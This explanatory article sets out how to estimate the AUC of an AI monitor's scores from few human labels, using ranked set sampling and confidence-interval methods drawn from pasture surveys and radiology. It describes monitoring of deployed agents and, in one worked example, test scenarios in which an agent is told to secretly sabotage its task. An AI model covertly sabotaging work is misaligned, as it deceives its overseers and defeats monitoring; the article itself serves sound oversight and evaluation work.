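# Ranked set sampling for choosing which model outputs get human labels, and confidence intervals for a monitor's AUC

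## The problem: monitor scores, human labels and the area under the ROC curve

Companies that run AI agents keep a transcript of each interaction or task and use software called a monitor to search the transcripts for trouble. It gives each transcript a monitor score, which is higher the more suspicious the transcript looks. To evaluate the scores, a human auditor carefully reads some of the transcripts in full, checks what the agent did, and labels each one harmful or harmless. Labeling takes expert time, so an audit may have a budget of a few hundred labels for a pool of millions of transcripts.

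The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, is the usual summary of how well a monitor's scores separate harmful from harmless transcripts. Estimating it from a small number of human labels means deciding which transcripts to label and how far to trust the estimate. Statisticians outside AI have a method for each problem. Ranked set sampling uses quick, rough orderings to decide which units get a measurement that is hard to obtain. Empirical likelihood produces confidence intervals without assuming that the data follow a normal or any other named distribution. Whether these methods help with a monitor depends a good deal on which measurement is hard to obtain.

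In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies. An alert can trigger automated safeguards or a human review, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes on the model's internal activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and finally people. The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately attacking the system, and safety teams reviewed them. An audit also needs to sample transcripts with low scores, because any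 harm the monitor missed is among them and nobody would otherwise read them.

### A dozen transcripts

In this invented example, a monitor scored twelve transcripts from 0 to 100, and auditors then labelled four of them harmful and eight harmless. The monitor flags every transcript that scores at or above a threshold. The table shows the results of lowering the threshold one score at a time.

| Threshold | Transcripts with this score | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged |
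|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | harmful | 1 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| 81 | harmful | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| 74 | harmless | 2 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| 60 | one harmful, one harmless | 3 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| 48 | harmless | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| 41 | harmless | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| 35 | harmful | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| 30 | harmless | 4 of 4 | 5 of 8 |
| 22 | harmless | 4 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| 15 | harmless | 4 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| 8 | harmless | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |

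The ROC curve plots the share of harmful transcripts flagged (vertical axis) against the share of harmless ones flagged (horizontal axis). It starts in the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, and rises halfway up before the monitor flags any harmless transcripts. A harmful and a harmless transcript both score 60, so both shares increase at that threshold and the curve runs diagonally. The curve reaches the top at a threshold of 35, where the monitor also flags half of the harmless transcripts, and then runs flat to the top right corner.

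The area under the curve is the sum of four strips. The first eighth of the horizontal axis has height 1/2 and contributes 0.0625. The next eighth, where the curve slopes upward, has an average height of 0.625 and contributes 0.078. The next two eighths have height 3/4 and contribute 0.1875, and the remaining half of the axis, at height 1, contributes 0.5. The total is 0.828.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Four harmful and eight harmless transcripts make 32 pairs. A pair counts as one point if the harmful transcript has the higher score, half a point if the scores tie, and zero otherwise. The harmful transcripts at 92 and 81 score higher than all eight harmless ones. The one at 60 scores higher than six and ties with one, and the one at 35 scores higher than four. The total is 26.5 points out of 32, or 0.828. This share is the Mann–Whitney estimate, named after an older test for comparing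 two samples.

Bamber (1975), in *The area above the ordinal dominance graph*, proved that the two calculations always agree. The drawing makes it plausible. Each harmless transcript accounts for one eighth of the horizontal axis, and the average height of the curve over that eighth is the share of harmful transcripts that outscore it, with a tie counting one half. The area averages those eight shares, and so does the pair count. For a whole population, with $X$ the score of a random harmful transcript and $Y$ that of a random harmless one, the identity reads

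$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(X > Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(X = Y),$$

which is the form that Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2021), in *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking*, use. Scores that carry no information give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) brought this reading of the area to radiologists. In its example, one reader rated the CT images of 109 patients, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Counting pairs and adding up the strips both gave an area of 0.893. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, and Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the coarse scale and its many ties.

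The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. It also doesn't depend on how common harm is, which can mislead anyone who wants to know how many alarms are false. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, simulated models that predict self-harm from health records. When self-harm followed 0.46% of visits, a logistic regression built on a million visits had an AUC of 0.863, and 5.1% of the visits it flagged as roughly the top twentieth by risk were true cases. When the rate was 1.84%, the AUC was almost the same, at 0.847, but the share of true cases among the flagged visits tripled to 15.6%.

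### The standard error, and why the smaller group sets it

A different sample of twelve transcripts would have given a different estimate. The standard error measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Treating the 32 pairs as independent observations would give a poor estimate of the standard error, because many pairs share a transcript. For example, the harmful transcript with a score of 35 accounts for four wrongly ordered pairs.

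The standard error that most software now reports comes from DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*. It works with transcripts instead of pairs. The placement value of a harmful transcript is the share of harmless scores below its own, with a tie counting one half. In the example the four harmful transcripts have placement values of 1, 1, 0.8125 and 0.5. Each harmless transcript likewise has the share of harmful scores above its own: 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.75 and then 1 four times. Both lists average 0.828, the AUC. Write $S_{\text{harmful}}$ and $S_{\text{harmless}}$ for the sample variances of the two lists, and $m$ and $n$ for the numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts. Then, as Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, sets out,

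$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S_{\text{harmful}}}{m} + \frac{S_{\text{harmless}}}{n}}.$$

Here that is the square root of 0.0557/4 + 0.0399/8, or 0.137.

*Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates of the areas under receiver operating characteristic* (1997) points out that the placement form's simple structure shows what drives the uncertainty. Each group's variance is divided by that group's count, so the four harmful transcripts account for nearly three quarters of the total variance. If the auditors labeled unlimited harmless transcripts, the second term would vanish, but the standard error would fall only to 0.118. Four more harmful transcripts with the same spread would lower it to 0.109.

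The effect is much larger at realistic sizes. For planning, Hanley and McNeil give a formula that needs only the two counts and a guess at the AUC, written $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (m-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{mn}.$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two random harmful transcripts both outscore one random harmless transcript, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random harmful transcript outscores two random harmless ones. Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the score distributions hardly affects the result. They suggest $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$, which hold exactly for exponential distributions. The formula is closely related to DeLong's, because $Q_2-\theta^2$ is the population variance of the harmful placement values, and with many labels it is divided by $m$ alone. For an AUC of 0.85, the formula gives these values.

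| Harmful labels | Harmless labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.044 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 1,980 | 0.054 |
| 40 | 980 | 0.039 |

A thousand labels from a pool in which 2% of transcripts are harmful give a less precise AUC estimate than eighty labels split evenly between harmful and harmless transcripts. Labeling another thousand would barely improve the estimate if none of them were harmful.

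In simulations by Minus and colleagues, errors in the AUC depended on the size of the smaller class, and the event rate had no effect beyond limiting that size. They started from about three million mental-health visits, generated outcomes at three event rates between 0.46% and 1.84%, and varied the training data from 5,000 visits to a million. They repeated each set-up 2,500 times.

### Confidence intervals and coverage

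The standard 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For the dozen transcripts, that is 0.56 to 1.10. The lower end reflects how little twelve transcripts can establish, but the upper end is impossible because an AUC cannot exceed 1.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should have 95% coverage, meaning that the interval contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples. An auditor with one sample can't observe coverage, so researchers measure it by simulation. They fix the true AUC, draw thousands of samples, compute an interval from each and count how many intervals contain the true AUC. If coverage is 85%, the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, and they miss the true AUC three times as often as people relying on them expect.

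In simulations by Minus and colleagues, the standard formula-based intervals had poor coverage with few events and reached the proper level by about 1,837 events. This requirement, which would be hopeless for a human audit, doesn't carry over to a monitor that is finished before the audit begins. That case is easier because much of the poor coverage in the simulations came from having to train models with 149 predictors on the same scarce events.

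Credit scoring is a closer comparison. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves when the number of defaults is small* (2009) describes how Engelmann and colleagues took scores for a huge set of borrowers, treated the AUC in the full set as the truth, and drew small subsamples. Even with ten defaulters, the standard intervals covered the true value. Cleves compared DeLong's standard error with two others, including Hanley and McNeil's, in 100 simulated set-ups with 5,000 samples each. For continuous scores, all three were close to the true value with at least 25 cases per group. With ten per group, however, they tended to be too small, and the error grew as the two groups' scores moved further apart.

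That pattern is awkward for safety work, where one hopes to have a good monitor and few known harms. Symmetric intervals also fit poorly when the true AUC is close to 1. Hanley and McNeil found that the estimates then cluster just below 1, with a tail towards 0.5, so a symmetric interval extends too high and not low enough. For the CT images, the symmetric interval around the smoothed area ran from 84.5% to 96.5%, while an asymmetric one, read from binomial charts, ran from 82.4% to 95.1%. Empirical likelihood intervals can also be asymmetric, and the data determine their shape.

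### Which measurement is costly

The dozen transcripts came with both scores and labels. A real study has to pay for at least one of these, so it introduces a third quantity, the ranker. This is a cheap score or judgement used to put transcripts in order before anyone pays for a costly measurement. Rankers, monitor scores and labels are easy to mix up, partly because a person can supply any of them. Someone who glances at five transcripts and orders them by how bad they look is acting as a ranker. An expert who studies one transcript and rates its suspiciousness as 70 out of 100 is acting as a monitor, and the AUC of the expert's scores can be estimated in the same way as for software. A person's verdict is a label only if the study treats it as the truth.

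Polo and Miot (2020), in *Use of ROC curves in clinical and experimental studies*, insist that ROC analysis depends on classifying the cases unequivocally beforehand, for example by autopsy. A human verdict on a transcript is less definitive than an autopsy. Auditors should at least reach it without seeing the monitor score, because a verdict influenced by the score will tend to agree with it and raise the AUC.

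In the costly-score problem, the researchers already know the labels, but the score is expensive to obtain. Suppose a lab has built 400 test scenarios for an agent, telling it to sabotage the task in secret in half of them and giving it ordinary instructions in the rest. The lab then knows each label, provided it discards the runs in which the agent was told to sabotage the task but refused or didn't do so. It wants to know how well a security expert can tell the two kinds apart, and the expert needs forty minutes to rate one transcript. If the lab can afford eighty ratings, it can use forty on each group, which gives a standard error of about 0.044 if the AUC is near 0.85. It can also have a small model order the transcripts within each group to help choose which ones the expert reads. Hanley and McNeil's CT example has the same structure, since the patients' true condition is on file and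 the score is a radiologist's reading. The theory of ranked sets for the AUC also assumes that the labels are known and the score is costly.

A monitor audit usually faces the costly-label problem, in which every transcript already has a score but labels are expensive. Suppose a monitor has scored 200,000 transcripts from a month of deployment and the auditors can afford 500 labels. They can't reserve a fixed number of labels for harmful transcripts, because nobody knows which ones are harmful. Simple random sampling gives every transcript the same chance of selection and ignores the ranks of the monitor's scores. If one transcript in 200 is harmful, a sample of 500 will contain two or three harmful transcripts on average. About one time in twelve it will contain none, and the AUC can't be estimated because there are no pairs of harmful and harmless transcripts to compare.

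One remedy is to rank transcripts by monitor score and label more of the high-scoring ones, but then the sample depends on the score being evaluated. High-scoring transcripts from both classes will be over-represented, and the plain Mann–Whitney estimate of the AUC will generally be wrong unless the auditors correct for how they selected the transcripts.

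## 1952 to 1977: ranked sets for estimating a mean

Choosing units by rank can give an unbiased estimate, as long as every rank gets its proper share. McIntyre introduced the idea in *A method for unbiased selective sampling, using ranked sets* (1952), while looking for a better way to estimate the average yield of a pasture. Measuring one small plot exactly means cutting, drying and weighing the grass, so a survey can measure only a few plots, and a few random plots may all happen to be sparse. But a person who knows grassland can usually see which of three plots has the most grass.

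McIntyre used the surveyor's judgment by eye only to rank plots within small random groups, and fixed in advance which rank to measure. If the surveyor had instead used that skill to pick plots that looked typical, the result would have depended on the surveyor's idea of typical. Sinha (2005), in *On Some Recent Developments in Ranked Set Sampling*, describes McIntyre's method as combining the convenience of hand-picking with the control of random sampling.

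McIntyre gave no rigorous proofs, and by Sinha's account nobody took up the method for about fourteen years. Halls and Dell then tried it in a Texas forest in 1966 and named it ranked set sampling. In 1968, Takahasi and Wakimoto worked out the mathematics in *On Unbiased Estimates of the Population Mean Based on the Sample Stratified*, without referring to McIntyre. Their examples were neighbouring trees and bacteria under a microscope, where a glance shows which of two or three is tallest or longest but an exact measurement takes work.

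### One cycle with set size 3

The surveyor picks nine plots at random and divides them at random into three sets of three, then ranks the plots within each set by eye and measures one plot from each set.

| Set | Judged lowest | Judged middle | Judged highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | measure | leave | leave |
| B | leave | measure | leave |
| C | leave | leave | measure |

This completes one cycle, in which the surveyor has ranked nine plots and measured three. The estimate is the ordinary average of the three measurements. Four cycles would require ranking 36 plots and measuring 12. In general, $r$ cycles with set size $k$ require ranking $k^2r$ units and measuring $kr$. With four cycles, the four measured plots judged lowest in their sets form one rank stratum, the four judged middle form another, and the four judged highest form the third. The design is balanced because the rank strata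 are equal in size.

In its guide *Ranked Set Sampling* (1995), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) illustrates the procedure with students' heights. A researcher invites three random students to breakfast and measures the shortest, three others to lunch and measures the middle one, and three more to dinner and measures the tallest. The three measured students are much less likely to all be tall than three picked purely at random, because the one measured at breakfast was the shortest of three.

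Using separate meals matters because measuring all three students at breakfast would give a simple random sample of three, and ordering them would not change their average.

### Why the balanced mean is unbiased

Suppose someone draws a set of $k$ units, puts them in order and then picks one of them by lottery, ignoring the order. The chosen unit is simply a random draw from the population. It is also equally likely to hold each of the $k$ ranks. If $F$ is the distribution of the population and $F_i$ the distribution of units that hold rank $i$, then

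$$F(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_i(x).$$

For a population of any shape, the rank distributions average to the population distribution, so their means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ average to the population mean $\mu$. A balanced sample has the same number of units from each rank, so the expected value of its average is $\mu$.

Wolfe, in *Ranked Set Sampling*, reaches the same result by algebra. If the ranking is perfect and the population has density $f$, the $i$-th smallest of $k$ units has density

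$$f_i(x) = k\binom{k-1}{i-1}F(x)^{i-1}\,[1-F(x)]^{k-i}f(x).$$

This is $k f(x)$ times the binomial probability that exactly $i-1$ of the other $k-1$ units fall below $x$. Those probabilities sum to 1 over the $k$ ranks, so the densities sum to $k f(x)$ and their average is $f(x)$.

### How much precision the ranks add

The lottery argument also gives the variance. The measurement of a randomly drawn unit varies for two reasons: units of the same rank differ from one another, and the ranks have different means. Write $\sigma^2$ for the population variance and $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance among units of rank $i$. Then

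$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\mu_i-\mu)^2.$$

A balanced design fixes how many units of each rank enter the sample, which removes the part of the variation that comes from the rank means. Since the $N = kr$ measured units come from separate sets, they are independent, and the variance of their average is the mean of the $\sigma_i^2$ divided by $N$. Substituting from the equation above gives

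$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{ranked set mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N} - \frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\mu_i-\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the variance of the mean of a simple random sample with $N$ measurements. The subtracted term is larger when the rank means are further apart. It can't be negative, so a balanced ranked set sample is never less precise than a simple random sample with the same number of measurements.

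For example, a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the mean of two random measurements has variance 1/24. With set size 2, the smaller of two draws has mean 1/3 and the larger has mean 2/3. Each is 1/6 from the population mean, so the variance of the rank means is 1/36. The ranked set mean of two measurements then has variance (1/12 − 1/36)/2, or 1/36. The variance under random sampling is 1.5 times as large.

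This ratio, the relative efficiency, is the variance under simple random sampling divided by the variance under ranked set sampling, with equal numbers of measured units. At a ratio of 1.5, 100 ranked set measurements estimate the mean as precisely as 150 random ones. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is only 18% lower than with 100 random measurements.

For larger sets from the same uniform variable, the rank means lie at $1/(k+1), 2/(k+1)$ and so on, and the relative efficiency is exactly $(k+1)/2$. Takahasi and Wakimoto proved that no continuous distribution with a finite variance gives a higher relative efficiency in a balanced design. McIntyre's figure for typical single-peaked distributions was slightly less than $(k+1)/2$. Takahasi and Wakimoto also proved that a larger set always gives a more precise mean when the ranking is perfect, but they expected two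 or three units to be the practical limit for ranking by eye. Their bound applies to continuous measurements, such as weights or detailed ratings, and yes-or-no labels need a separate calculation.

### Unequal numbers in the rank strata

For skewed populations, McIntyre suggested measuring some ranks more often than others. In a field where most plots are sparse and a few are very lush, the plots judged lowest in their sets will be much alike, while the ones judged highest will differ widely, so more of the measurements should go to the higher ranks. The best allocation for estimating a mean makes the number of measurements in each rank stratum proportional to the standard deviation within that stratum. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation and use it for ordinary strata too.

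In an unbalanced design, the plain average of all measurements is generally biased, because some ranks are over-represented. The remedy is to average within each rank stratum and then take the simple average of those $k$ averages. With $n_i$ measured units in rank stratum $i$, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}.$$

To estimate this from data, an analyst replaces each $\sigma_i^2$ with the sample variance in that rank stratum, as Moon and Ahn (2025) do in their software package *generalRSS*. This requires at least two measurements per rank. Moon and Ahn point out that many designs become unbalanced by accident when planned measurements go missing.

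Takahasi and Wakimoto computed the relative efficiency of both designs under perfect ranking. The Burr distribution in the last row has a long right tail.

| Population | Balanced, set size 2 | Balanced, set size 3 | Neyman, set size 2 | Neyman, set size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| Normal | 1.47 | 1.91 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Exponential | 1.33 | 1.64 | 1.53 | 2.04 |
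| Burr | 1.14 | 1.24 | 1.61 | 2.16 |

Measuring unequal numbers of units at each rank gains almost nothing for symmetric populations. For the long-tailed population, the balanced design gains little, while Neyman allocation more than doubles the precision at set size 3. Takahasi and Wakimoto showed that the relative efficiency under unequal allocation can approach the set size $k$, but only for extremely skewed populations.

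Soil contamination can be close to that extreme. The EPA guide describes a study by Patil, Sinha and Taillie of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along a gas pipeline in Pennsylvania. A balanced design with set size 3 and perfect ranks reduced the variance by only 7% on the more skewed of two sampling grids and by 16% on the other.

Neyman allocation relies on standard deviations that are unknown before the survey, and a bad guess can increase the variance of the estimate. Take the uniform variable again, with set size 2 and six measurements. Measuring three units from each rank gives a variance of 1/108, compared with 1/72 for a simple random sample. Measuring one from the lower rank and five from the upper gives 1/60, which is worse than simple random sampling. Only balanced designs are guaranteed to do no worse than simple random sampling, although the EPA guide's foreword states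 this guarantee for ranked set sampling in general. Elsewhere, the guide warns that a poor unequal allocation can do worse, as do Moon and Ahn.

Halls and Dell's trial in Texas allows a comparison of both designs. According to the EPA guide, they placed three small metal frames at random within a circle of 13 feet radius at each of more than 120 places on a 300-acre tract. They clipped, dried and weighed the plants in every frame, so they could later calculate what each design would have given. For browse, the woody growth that animals eat, the standard deviations of the low, middle and high ranks were roughly in the ratio 1:2:4. The estimated mean had a variance of 4.55 with one frame picked at random from each of the 126 sets, 2.18 with nearly equal numbers from each rank, and 1.91 with 14 low, 40 middle and 72 high frames.

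The ratio of 4.55 to 2.18 is 2.09, which can be just above the theoretical maximum of 2 because the variances were estimates and the ranks weren't exactly balanced. The figures also reflect perfect ranking, since Halls and Dell ordered the frames by their known weights.

### Ranking errors

A person ordering plots by eye will sometimes make mistakes. Dell and Clutter modeled these mistakes in 1972. *Imperfect Ranking Models for Ranked-Set Sampling* (Stark and Wolfe, 2007) describes their model, in which the ranker perceives each unit's true value plus a random error and orders the units by these perceived values. Dell and Clutter showed that the balanced mean remains unbiased however large the errors are, and that it is at least as precise as the mean of a simple random sample with the same number of measurements.

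This follows from the lottery argument, because a unit picked at random from a set is equally likely to hold each *judged* rank, whether or not the judgement is right. The distributions of values at each judged rank therefore still average to the population distribution, and the derivation of the variance still holds with the judged-rank means in place of the true ones. Ranking errors mix units of different true ranks, which pulls the judged-rank means together and reduces the gain.

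Suppose a ranker sorts sets of three from the uniform variable and makes some errors. The unit judged lowest is the lowest nine times in ten and otherwise the middle one. Likewise, the unit judged highest is the highest nine times in ten and otherwise the middle one. The unit judged middle is right eight times in ten and is otherwise equally likely to be the lowest or the highest. With perfect ranking, the means of the three judged units would be 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The errors move them to 0.275, 0.5 and 0.725, which still average 0.5, and the relative efficiency falls from 2 to 1.68. If the ranker guesses at random, all three means are 0.5, the subtracted term is zero and the variance is that of simple random sampling. Mahdizadeh and Zamanzade (2016), in *Kernel-based estimation of P(X > Y) in ranked set sampling*, use the same averaging property to study ranking errors when the target is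 an AUC.

This protection holds only if the sets are random and the surveyor decides which rank to measure before looking at the set. It is lost if the surveyor skips a plot because it looks awkward to cut and measures the next one instead. Unbalanced designs are also more vulnerable to poor ranking. Their mean stays unbiased if the analyst gives each rank stratum equal weight, but with useless ranks the one-and-five design above has a variance of 0.3$\sigma^2$, compared with 0.167$\sigma^2$ for six random measurements.

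Field data suggest that ordinary observers rank well enough to keep much of the gain. In Halls and Dell's trial, a professional range specialist and a woods worker ranked the frames independently and got practically the same results. Cobby and colleagues compared several observers on English grassland in 1985, again with sets of three. According to the EPA guide's summary of their last experiment, on mixed grass and clover, perfect ranking of total plant mass would have given a relative efficiency of 1.55, while the best observer achieved 1.51 and the worst 1.36.

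In the two experiments where the three plots of a set came from the same location, even perfect ranking of plant mass would have given only 1.31 and 1.40, because neighbouring plots tend to be alike. Cobby and colleagues concluded that this clustering did the most harm and recommended spacing the plots of a set as far apart as possible.

Dell and Clutter's model is simpler than real judgement. According to Stark and Wolfe, Dell and Clutter recognised that a person's errors can depend on how many units are in the set and what the other units look like. Larger sets are harder to order, so the theorem that bigger sets are always better doesn't settle the choice of set size in practice.

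### Ranking by a correlated variable

Items can also be ranked by a measured variable. For example, soil inspectors can rank samples with a cheap test for total organic halides before paying a laboratory to measure particular solvents. In 1977 Stokes showed how the gain from this kind of ranking depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the cheap variable and the costly one.

Under a normal model the calculation is short. A unit whose cheap value is one standard deviation above average has an expected costly value $\rho$ standard deviations above average. Ranking by the cheap variable therefore shrinks the distances between the rank means and $\mu$ by a factor of $\rho$, and their spread by $\rho^2$. With set size 3 and perfect ranks, the rank means of a normal variable lie at 0.846 standard deviations below the mean, at the mean, and 0.846 above it. Their spread is 0.477$\sigma^2$, so the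 relative efficiency is

$$\frac{1}{1-0.477\,\rho^2}.$$

Perfect ranks give a relative efficiency of 1.91. At a correlation of 0.7, $\rho^2$ is 0.49 and the relative efficiency falls to 1.31, so the method loses about two thirds of its advantage. *Model based inference using ranked set samples* tabulates the relative efficiency for other set sizes, and the row for 0.7 comes from the same formula.

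| Correlation | Set size 2 | Set size 3 | Set size 4 | Set size 5 | Set size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.77 | 3.19 |
| 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 2.07 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.37 | 1.48 | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| 0.70 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.46 | 1.51 |
| 0.50 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 1.21 |

Larger sets hardly help when the ranker is weak, because the relative efficiency can't exceed $1/(1-\rho^2)$ however large the set. This limit is 1.96 at a correlation $\rho$ of 0.7 and 1.33 at 0.5.

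Stark and Wolfe consider Stokes's assumptions very restrictive. The ranking variable and the variable of interest must have distributions of the same shape after standardization, which few real pairs will satisfy exactly. Correlation can also understate how well a variable ranks. If the ranking variable always rises with the variable of interest, but along a curve, it orders every set perfectly even though the correlation is below 1.

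When the ranker is numerical, an analyst can use its values as well as their order. *Regression estimator in ranked set sampling* proposes an estimator that ranks units by a numerical variable and also uses that variable's values to adjust the mean. Under a normal model with a known population mean for the ranking variable, this estimator is more efficient than the plain ranked set mean unless the correlation is below 0.4. Plain ranked sets are therefore most attractive when people rank the units by judgement, without numerical scores.

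### When ranking pays

All these comparisons hold the number of measurements fixed and treat ranking as free. If ranking costs money, the same budget buys fewer measurements. *Model based inference using ranked set samples* gives the condition for breaking even. Let $d$ be the cost of drawing a unit, $s$ the cost of obtaining its cheap value and $M$ the cost of the full measurement. Ranked set sampling gives at least as precise a mean for the same money if

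$$\text{relative efficiency} \;\geq\; \frac{kd + ks + M}{d + M}.$$

The right-hand side is the cost of one ranked set measurement divided by the cost of one random measurement. For ranking by eye, the cost of the pairwise comparisons replaces $ks$. Sorting a set takes about $(k+2)(k-1)/4$ comparisons on average, or 2.5 for a set of three. This assumes the ranker is consistent, so someone who puts A below B and B below C doesn't need to compare A with C.

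The security expert from the costly-score example needs forty minutes to rate one transcript. Suppose the lab wants to estimate the expert's average rating of the 200 sabotage transcripts and can afford forty ratings. The transcripts are already on file, so drawing them costs nothing. A junior colleague, whose time costs as much as the expert's, ranks them in sets of three and needs two minutes to judge which of two transcripts looks more suspicious. Ranking then adds five minutes per rating, so the cost ratio is 45/40, or 1.125. Under the normal model, ranking is worth its cost if its correlation with the expert's ratings is above about 0.48. If each comparison takes five minutes instead, the cost ratio is 1.31 and the required correlation is about 0.71.

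A small model that scores all 200 transcripts for a few cents brings the ratio close to 1, and then almost any informative ranking is worth its cost in a balanced design. Cheap ranking also favours larger sets. *Ranked Set Sampling* (Nahhas, Wolfe and Chen, 2002) allowed for both costs and ranking errors and found that the best set sizes were generally larger than statisticians had expected. In this example the set size can be at most 5, because forty ratings at that size use all 200 transcripts, and set size 6 would need 240. At a correlation of 0.7, set size 5 has a relative efficiency of 1.46 under the normal model, so the forty ratings would estimate the mean about as precisely as 58 ratings of randomly chosen transcripts. That figure is approximate, because the theory assumes a population much larger than the sample.

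## 1988 to 2008: ranked sets for comparing two groups

The AUC depends on how the scores of two groups are distributed relative to each other, so a theory of means wasn't enough to estimate it. In 1988, Stokes and Sager extended ranked set sampling from estimating means to estimating whole distributions. Wolfe credits them with the first nonparametric analysis of ranked set measurements, meaning one that assumes no particular shape for the population.

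### The distribution function

The distribution function $F(t)$ is the share of a population at or below the value $t$. Stokes and Sager estimated it in the obvious way, as the share of the measured units at or below $t$. For a fixed $t$, each measured unit counts as 1 if it is at or below $t$ and as 0 otherwise, and the estimate is the average of these ones and zeros. The results for a mean therefore carry over. In a balanced design the estimate is unbiased, and with $N$ measurements its variance is

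$$\frac{1}{N}\left[F(t)\,(1-F(t)) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(F_i(t)-F(t)\big)^2\right],$$

where $F_i(t)$ is the share at or below $t$ among units of rank $i$. Without the subtracted sum, this is the variance under simple random sampling, so ranked sets do at least as well at every value of $t$.

The gain from ranked sets depends on $t$. With set size 2 and perfect ranking, the relative efficiency is $1/(1-F(t)(1-F(t)))$, which is 1.33 at the median, 1.05 at the 95th percentile and 1.01 at the 99th. Ranked sets therefore barely help in estimating how many harmless transcripts score above a threshold that flags only 1% of them. They can help more with the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

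### Counting pairs from two ranked set samples

In 1992 Bohn and Wolfe took a balanced ranked set sample from each of two groups and compared every measurement in one with every measurement in the other. Their statistic is the number of pairs in which the measurement from the second group is higher. Dividing it by the total number of pairs gives the Mann–Whitney estimate, calculated as it was for the dozen transcripts.

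To test whether the two groups have the same distribution, Bohn and Wolfe needed to know how often each count would occur if the groups were identical. In that case, all orderings of the measurements are equally likely under simple random sampling, but not with ranked sets, because a unit that ranked lowest in its set will usually fall below one that ranked highest in another. Wolfe works through the smallest case, with set size 2 and one cycle per group, which gives four measurements. The 24 possible orderings have probabilities from 1/280 to 41/280, instead of 1/24 each. Adding these up for each count gives the following distributions.

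| Pairs in which the second group is higher | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Ranked sets | 0.100 | 0.189 | 0.422 | 0.189 | 0.100 |

The true AUC here is 0.5, so counts of 0 and 4 are misleading, and ranked sets make them much rarer. The standard error of the Mann–Whitney estimate falls from 0.32 to 0.27, a relative efficiency of 1.42.

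With perfect ranking, these probabilities are the same for every continuous distribution, so the test needs no assumption about shape. Bohn and Wolfe showed in 1994 that ranking errors destroy this property. Errors make extreme counts more common again, so a test calibrated for perfect ranking too often finds differences that don't exist. Fligner and MacEachern (2006), in *Nonparametric two-sample methods for ranked-set sample data*, offered an alternative that splits the data by rank and needs essentially no assumptions about the ranking errors. However, it addresses differences between the centers of the two distributions, but the AUC requires comparisons across ranks as well as within them.

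### The location-shift assumption

Bohn and Wolfe also estimated how far apart the two groups are. For this they assumed a location shift, in which the second group's distribution $G$ has exactly the same shape as the first group's and only sits further along the scale:

$$G(t) = F(t-\Delta).$$

A fertilizer that added 50 grams of grass to every plot would produce such a shift. The number $\Delta$ then describes the whole difference between treated and untreated plots, and Bohn and Wolfe derived a confidence interval for it.

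Monitor scores are unlikely to behave this way. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with a median of 5 for harmless transcripts and 60 for harmful ones. A location shift would have to be 55 points, so a harmless transcript that scored 70 by mistake would need a harmful counterpart at 125, above the maximum. No harmful transcript could score below 55, which would rule out most of the missed harms an audit is meant to find.

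Converting the scores to log-odds would remove the ceiling at 100 without changing the AUC, because it keeps their order. But the two groups would still need equal spread on the new scale. There is little reason to expect this, because harmful transcripts range from blatant to well-hidden sabotage, while most harmless ones are routine work.

Counting pairs doesn't require assuming that one group's distribution is a shifted copy of the other's, but the variance of the count is hard to work out when the distributions differ in shape. Ghosh and Tiwari (2006), in *Empirical process approach to some two-sample problems based on ranked set samples*, derived the count's large-sample distribution for two continuous populations without that assumption, for both balanced and unbalanced designs. Their result for balanced samples agrees with Bohn and Wolfe's in large samples.

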